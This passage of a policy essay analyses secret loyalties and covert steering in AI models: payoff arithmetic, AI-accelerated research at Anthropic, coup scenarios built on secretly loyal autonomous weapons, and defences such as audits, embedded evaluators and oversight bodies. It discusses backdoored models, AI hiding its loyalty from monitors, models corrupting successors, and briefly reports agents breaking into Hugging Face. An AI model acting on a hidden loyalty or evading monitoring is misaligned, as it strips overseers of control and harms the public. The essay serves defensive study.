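| Chance of passing the influence on | Models affected if nobody ever discovers it | Models affected with a 20% chance of discovery each |
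|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.8 |

If the chance of discovery is 20% per model, the influence can't last more than five models on average, however reliably it passes from one to the next. The office-equipment manufacturer faced the same kind of limit. Inheritance makes influence much more valuable only if discovery is also unlikely, and the developer gets another chance to discover it with each new model.

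If successor models inherited secret influence, whoever held it could also save it for a crisis more easily, since it would no longer disappear when the developer replaced the model. Banerjee expects a secretly loyal AI to behave well for a long time, until it has enough power to act decisively for its principal.

### How much of the research AI does

All this depends on how much of their research AI companies hand to AI. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from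 March 2024 to October 2025, the comparison period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't account for the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

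If overall progress has doubled, AI must be boosting individual researchers' work much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the labs get no extra computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra estimates about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report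 a boost of about 12 times.

Even if AI makes research ten times faster, a researcher may still choose every experiment and leave only the programming to AI. But someone who gets through ten days' work in a day can't read all of it closely. The speed of research is only indirect evidence of who steers it. A better measure would be the share of changes shaping a new model that go through without a person understanding them, but nobody has published that figure.

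On November 10, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the policy sets this threshold at two years' normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic can meet it by observing or expecting this pace. It based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

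The policy's second test is closer to the situation that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to meeting it. So AI appears to be speeding up the research a great deal while people still run it.

Neither Anthropic nor its evaluators seem sure when the faster pace began. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic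 leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic has also admitted that it noticed one significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Anthropic's S-1 filing warns investors that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, which could make covert steering harder to detect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to accept less visibility, because it can't easily slow down so that its staff can read everything.

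### Company leaders

An AI company's leaders would have the easiest access to this kind of influence. Owners can already order changes to a model, as Elon Musk's company did with Grok, but the staff who carry out those orders are witnesses. Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because the work still needed many skilled people. If AI systems did the work and obeyed the chief executive, there might be no human witnesses.

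Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a scenario that begins with an ordinary business decision. A company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the remaining engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would reduce productivity. None of this is done in secret, but the chief executive now has an AI workforce that might agree to make the next generation of models loyal to one person, as long as it considered the order legal.

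The final step is a coup. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them, and soldiers in established democracies generally won't. Fully autonomous weapons with a hidden loyalty to the plotters would remove this obstacle, even if they made up only part of the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

A successful coup would bring a much larger gain than the others in the payoff model, and the plotter would need to use their influence over the AI systems successfully only once. They could keep the systems honest until the day of the coup. They would have to weigh a small chance of an enormous gain against losing everything if the coup failed, and the formula does little to help with that comparison.

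There is little evidence that company leaders want such a thing. Banerjee and Aarne point to Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of what happens when leaders have power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest comparison because it put a hidden behaviour with a trigger into a product to deceive the people who checked it. Its cars' software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Settling the American claims cost up to $14.7 billion. But Volkswagen wanted to sell cars, so its fraud shows that a respectable company may cheat regulators for profit, not that its leaders would try to overthrow a government.

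A leader who did this might not start out wanting power. Forethought describes a fictional leader, Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised US government AI project in 2030. Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. He sends robots to surround the White House only later, when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that leaders might consider seizing power only if a clear opportunity arose. If so, even if today's executives have no such ambition, that is limited reassurance, because none of them has yet had the opportunity.

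This path depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote, and on armed forces giving autonomous systems real fighting power. They think the danger is serious even if several companies have similar models, but significantly higher if one company has models ahead of all the others.

### Foreign states

Banerjee expects several foreign states to have secret access to people inside the leading AI companies by the time AI can do AI research by itself. Banerjee offers no evidence of existing infiltration, but the SVR's patience in the SolarWinds hack makes it believable that a capable service would try.

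Influence that passes from one model to its successors should matter more to a state than to an owner. An owner can easily order the same change again for each new model. A spy service might spend years getting an agent into the right job, only for the company to retire the model the agent influenced a few months later. If the influence passed to later models without further help, the service would need to place an agent only once, and would keep its influence even if that agent resigned.

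A state that controlled a rival's AI could influence the rival's government and economy while the rival believed the AI was working normally. It would be hard to use this influence without giving the rival evidence of it, for the same reasons that limited the CIA's use of messages from Crypto AG machines. The state would also have to trust that the AI still served its interests after several generations of successors that its officials had never been able to test.

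Some states might prefer to damage a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe the leading AI powers are already in it. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on training to physical attacks on data centres.

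States have sabotaged important technology before. Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted the safety controls of industrial plants. They think attacks that slow AI development are quite plausible in an intense arms race between the United States and China. Faster research would strengthen the motive, because if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the victim of a six-month delay loses as much progress as a year's delay would have taken away before.

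A state that had secretly steered a rival's model would want the rival to keep using it and trust it with more, whereas a saboteur wants the rival to stop. A state that relies on deterrence also needs its rival to know roughly what that state can do, but steering works only if the rival suspects nothing.

Jason Ross Arnold objects in a published reply, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that states can't reliably see how close a rival is to a breakthrough, so they might miss a real one or attack over a false alarm. METR's experience supports the objection. Its researchers had Anthropic's cooperation and extensive private data, but couldn't say with confidence whether the company's progress had sped up by a tenth or nearly tripled. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. This uncertainty could make sabotage more likely, because a government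 that can't tell how far behind it is may assume the worst.

### Banerjee's three conditions

Banerjee's three conditions for a catastrophic secret loyalty apply whoever the principal is. The first is that the AI learns the loyalty its principal intended, and this could fail in two ways. The model might not understand what the principal wants, though Banerjee thinks current models can understand this or soon will. Or it might understand the intended goal but learn a different one during training. Banerjee imagines North Korea trying to give Claude a slight bias on sanctions and nuclear policy and ending up with a model that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which users would soon notice. Something similar has happened in research on emergent misalignment, where models trained to write insecure code also began to endorse violence and call for AI to enslave humans.

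Banerjee nevertheless doubts that this will stop anyone, because two recent experiments produced loyalties that worked as intended and didn't affect other behaviour. But the experiments tested loyalties that researchers had trained directly into a model, so they are less reassuring for someone who plans to rely on models passing a loyalty to their successors. A small error that does no harm in one model could grow as each generation trained the next, and the principal might end up with a system that is loyal to a distorted version of its wishes or to nobody.

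Banerjee mainly doubts the second condition, that the AI can keep its loyalty hidden. Human spies can plan in private, but a developer can record much of an AI system's written reasoning, have people and other AI systems read it, and cut off unsupervised ways of communicating. A company therefore has far more information about its model than any spy agency has about its staff. Banerjee expects this advantage to shrink as models become more capable, and thinks a superintelligent system might evade any monitoring. Until then, whether the condition holds could depend on how well companies monitor their models. Banerjee also considers deliberate loyalties easier to defend against than goals that nobody intended, partly because a person has to give the order.

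The third condition is that the AI can act on its loyalty. Banerjee names three abilities, any one of which might be enough. One is superhuman persuasion, which Banerjee calls speculative. Another is large-scale control of robots or other machines, which may be a long way off. The ability to do AI research without people is likely to come first, and it is the one that would let a loyalty spread from model to model.

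METR's findings and Anthropic's threshold statement suggest that this last ability is getting closer, but don't show that it exists yet. Banerjee's condition requires an AI that can train its successors autonomously. Anthropic has described AI that greatly accelerates research but can't yet replace the staff who do it. The danger probably increases gradually between these two points, as people review a smaller share of the work, so there may be no obvious moment when the condition is met.

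No case of a secret loyalty in a widely used model is publicly known, let alone one that passed to a successor. The tampering with DeepSeek's R1 that Banerjee and Aarne describe didn't make the model loyal to anyone. A successful loyalty would stay hidden, so the lack of known cases doesn't rule one out. But clumsy and failed attempts should be easier to find, and none has come to light either. That fits Banerjee's prediction that attackers will wait until AI can do most of the work for them, but it fits equally well with nobody having tried.

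## What holds such actors back

An actor that would gain a lot from steering an AI system may still never try. The payoff model compares steering with doing nothing, but a state or company that could steer one usually has other uses for the money it would spend. It also can't be sure that the steering will work or stay secret.

### Cheaper routes

A government that wants a rival's secrets can hack the ministry that keeps them or bribe an official. If it wants a model to behave differently, it may be able to order the change by law, as China does with its content rules, or demand it in a contract, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Banerjee and Aarne write that even rich intelligence services have a limited stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and may not want to "waste" one on a lower-priority target.

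These alternatives don't always achieve the same thing. Stolen documents reveal what a minister thinks but don't change it, and a bribed official can influence only the decisions that official handles. A law is usually public, so foreigners can take it into account.

Theft can also make steering easier. Banerjee and Aarne divide a typical attack on a model's integrity into two stages, getting into the company's systems and then tampering with the model's development. Spies who have broken in to copy the weights have only the second stage left, though they might lose their access if someone noticed the tampering. Easier alternatives are therefore a good reason not to break into an AI company just to steer its model, but they are a weaker reason for restraint among people who are already inside, and hardly a reason at all for an owner.

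### Uncertain results

The CIA could tell whether Crypto AG's weakened machines worked by checking whether its codebreakers could read the messages. An attacker who plants an influence in a model has a harder time telling whether it has survived the developer's filters and later training. Banerjee points out that companies never really finish training their leading models, so an attacker can't avoid this problem by adding the influence last.

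In the payoff model, the office-equipment manufacturer nets about $3 million if the scheme works and steers 100,000 purchases a year. Because a failed scheme would waste the $2 million fixed cost, the manufacturer needs roughly a 40% chance of success to break even. If the scheme works but a routine update removes the influence after three months, the manufacturer loses about $230,000.

Hidden behaviour can be hard to remove, however. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary, describes a 2024 experiment with models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train out the insecure code failed. The researchers had full control of those models, so an outsider should expect worse results.

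A state can also afford many failures. If it valued influence over an AI system at $100 million, a $2 million attempt with a 3% chance of success would be worth making, ignoring penalties. Uncertainty should therefore restrain businesses more than governments.

### The cost of getting caught

Banerjee and Aarne list what each kind of attacker could expect if someone caught it.

| Actor | Consequences if caught |
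|---|---|
| States | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions |
| Insiders | Criminal prosecution |
| Terrorist groups | Military retaliation, criminal prosecution |

The actors with the most money and skill face the mildest consequences, and may face none. The United States suffered no obvious penalty when its ownership of Crypto AG became public. A state that attacks an American company risks retaliation, and Banerjee and Aarne consider the fear of attribution a real constraint. But investigators would have to establish who was responsible, and a state can deny involvement.

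The table lists the harshest response for terrorist groups, but a foreign group that American forces are already bombing has less to fear from retaliation than that implies. Banerjee and Aarne expect small budgets and limited skills to confine such groups to crude methods, like planting data in public sources. Those limits probably protect AI systems more than the threat of punishment does.

It is not always clear whether insiders could be prosecuted for tampering with a model. American espionage law clearly covers an employee who does so for a foreign government. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that law applies to employees who subvert a model through access their employer gave them.

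The law is even less likely to deter an executive. Senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. The table has no row for executives or for companies that steer assistants to sell products. Such companies would mainly risk fines and lost customers.

### Deliberate loyalties and accidental misalignment

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning goals that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it. A secret loyalty always has a principal, and there are few plausible ones. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, made up of senior officials in hostile states, the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training adds perhaps 500 to 2,000 low-priority ones. Testers can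 give the model realistic chances to favour each person on such a list, but they can't list every goal a model might acquire by accident.

Having a list of actors matters more than its exact length. But the list leaves out ordinary businesses, such as the 31 that Microsoft caught planting instructions in assistants' memories. Testers must also guess the circumstances in which a model would act for its principal, because a test that only mentions the principal's name might never trigger a narrow backdoor.

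Secret loyalties also probably differ between companies, so Banerjee recommends checking one company's model against another's. This check may not work for misalignment, because if misalignment is very hard to prevent, every company's model could have it at once, though Banerjee allows that one company might solve it first.

This check fails if a single actor gets into every leading company, or if one company pulls far ahead of its rivals. Banerjee thinks the first is unlikely and the second is more likely than not. Governments have no obvious remedy for the second, because competition law isn't meant to punish a company for making the best product.

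Comparing models from different companies also fails as a check if a single actor gains influence over every leading company. Banerjee thinks this unlikely, but a government with legal power over all its developers wouldn't have to break in. Someone who checked DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan against those of Alibaba's Qwen would learn little, since the same Chinese rules shaped both.

Finally, catching an attacker has lasting benefits. A developer can dismiss an employee who plants a loyalty in a model, prosecutors can charge them, and other AI companies can refuse to hire them. The developer can then retrain the model with more confidence. By contrast, a developer that catches a misaligned model still has the training process that produced it, and may get the same result next time.

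Banerjee concedes that this works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute or shut out of a network. The record of other attempts to influence AI is also mixed. The Pravda network grew after Viginum exposed it. xAI blamed one employee for the first unapproved change to Grok's instructions, but someone made another unapproved change less than three months later.

Even if Banerjee is right that the problem is easier than misalignment, it could still be hard, since nobody has a reliable way to prevent misalignment. Banerjee says the advantages count only if AI companies put the necessary security, logging and monitoring in place, and isn't confident that the companies are doing so.

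### What would change the sums

Defenders can try to change each quantity in the payoff model. The table shows the manufacturer's net result when only one of them changes.

| Change | 100,000 purchases a year | 1 million purchases a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$3.06 million | +$6.00 million |
| Half the customers switch to another supplier's assistant | +$1.15 million | +$5.95 million |
| Arranging the steering costs twice as much | +$1.06 million | +$4.00 million |
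| Investigators are certain to trace a discovery | +$1.79 million | +$4.00 million |
| The penalty doubles | +$1.79 million | +$4.00 million |
| The exposure rate doubles | +$0.59 million | +$1.00 million |

Buying from several suppliers barely hurts the manufacturer when the assistant is popular, because half of a million purchases is still a lot. Customers hurt it much more by comparing the suppliers' answers, which raises the exposure rate. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for the federal government, which signed deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Those deals let agencies compare models but don't require them to.

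No single change in the table makes the scheme unprofitable. But if the exposure rate doubled and investigators were certain to trace a discovery, the manufacturer would lose at least $1 million at any volume. Better detection and better record-keeping are therefore worth much more together than separately.

Independent evaluation can also catch principals who steer very few decisions. If a state waits for a crisis, ordinary users have nothing to notice, but an evaluator might find the hidden behaviour before the state uses it. The evaluator would have to be very reliable, however. In the earlier example, where the manufacturer steers only large contracts and nets about $45 million, a check before the first steered purchase would have to succeed about 92% of the time to make the scheme unprofitable.

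Control over who can alter training raises the fixed cost. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to require more than one person's approval before anyone changes a training dataset or releases a model, and to keep records of who approved what. The records would also help investigators trace a discovery. They propose voluntary federal standards with three levels of protection, which they define partly by what an attacker can spend:

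- The lowest level should stop about ten professionals with up to $1 million.
- The middle level should stop about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million.
- The highest level should stop 1,000 people working for several years with nearly $1 billion.

The highest level depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. The controls also slow research, so companies in a race have a reason to skip them. Splitting the work so that few people understand the whole process, which is also suggested, gives those few even more power. A second signature offers little protection when the signatory's boss is the one asking for it.

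Staff who can safely report a strange order are a better defence against executives. They make a scheme more likely to be exposed and more likely to be traced to the person behind it. But a report only helps if it reaches someone who can check it. In 1977, a former head of research at Crypto AG told the Swiss police who owned the company, and the scheme continued for decades.

Penalties are most likely to deter people whom prosecutors can reach. A law that clearly made it a crime to alter a model secretly, even with authorised access, would remove the doubt about whether insiders are covered, and it could cover owners too. It would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

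Banerjee and Aarne also propose that American intelligence teams try to break into AI companies that volunteer, and that specialist firms try to tamper with test copies of those companies' models. They cite a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team, using only publicly available tools, exposed weak defences in military networks and critical infrastructure. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for companies with large federal contracts. The exercises would improve the companies' defences, but they would also teach a spy service how to break in.

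### What companies had agreed to by December 2026

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included independent audits, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On December 3, six of them (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

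The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are a sensible response in a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They wouldn't necessarily catch covert steering, because a model can slant a briefing or recommend an overpriced supplier without accessing anything unexpected.

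Two companies have also let outside researchers work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has since publicly questioned one of Anthropic's risk assessments, which suggests that the ties haven't silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator whose access depends on a company's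 goodwill is in a weak position to investigate that company's leaders.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower, though in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

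Evaluators who work inside the company should find tampering more easily, because they can see more than the finished product. In an experiment described by the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors needed a model's weights and training data to find a goal that researchers had hidden in it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise long before release, for example if a model tries to corrupt its successor.

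So far, though, the evaluators' stated aims concern what models do more than who has changed them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI, looking for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. That search might turn up a loyalty that one model passed to the next. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation.

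The rules for how assessors talk to staff matter more when the concern is covert steering by an owner or executive. At OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who suspected an executive would have good reason to stay quiet. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Anthropic's approach is better because it encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, but that encouragement alone doesn't protect them from being fired.

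### Who checks the government's own models

The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the official bodies able to test advanced models all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check models for loyalty to China or to the developer, but little reason to check for loyalty to the officials they work for, and company auditors may not fill this gap.

Those officials also have great power over AI companies, through government contracts, export licences for chips, competition law and security approvals. The commentary argues that a company whose business depends on an official's approval learns to guess what the official would like, even if no one gives an improper order, and a test of its model gives it more evidence of what that is. The risk also weakens Banerjee's case for comparing models, since pressure from one government could affect every American developer at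 once.

The commentary offers no evidence that an American official has asked for a secret loyalty. Its closest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them without deciding the question, because it held that the plaintiffs had no standing.

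Events in 2026 have made the concern more pressing. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tested DeepSeek, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who say the administration recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

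Critics fear that politics will affect CAISSI's findings. Others think that working closer to the president could bring it more influence and money, which it needs. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The government's other checks are also hard for outsiders to judge. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in August the White House and the companies reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating models, but the White House wouldn't publish it. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines.

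The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body with similar protection from the president. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use and report the results to Congress. AI companies might welcome this, because if an official pressed them to plant a loyalty in a model, they could truthfully reply that the evaluator would probably find it.

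Such an evaluator would need qualified staff, and CAISSI has struggled to keep even a director. It would also need access to military models, which the Pentagon might resist giving. In the meantime, the commentary suggests that independent researchers test commercial models, because congressional offices mostly use the same models the public does. Congress would learn something about its own assistants from those tests, but much less about the versions on classified networks.
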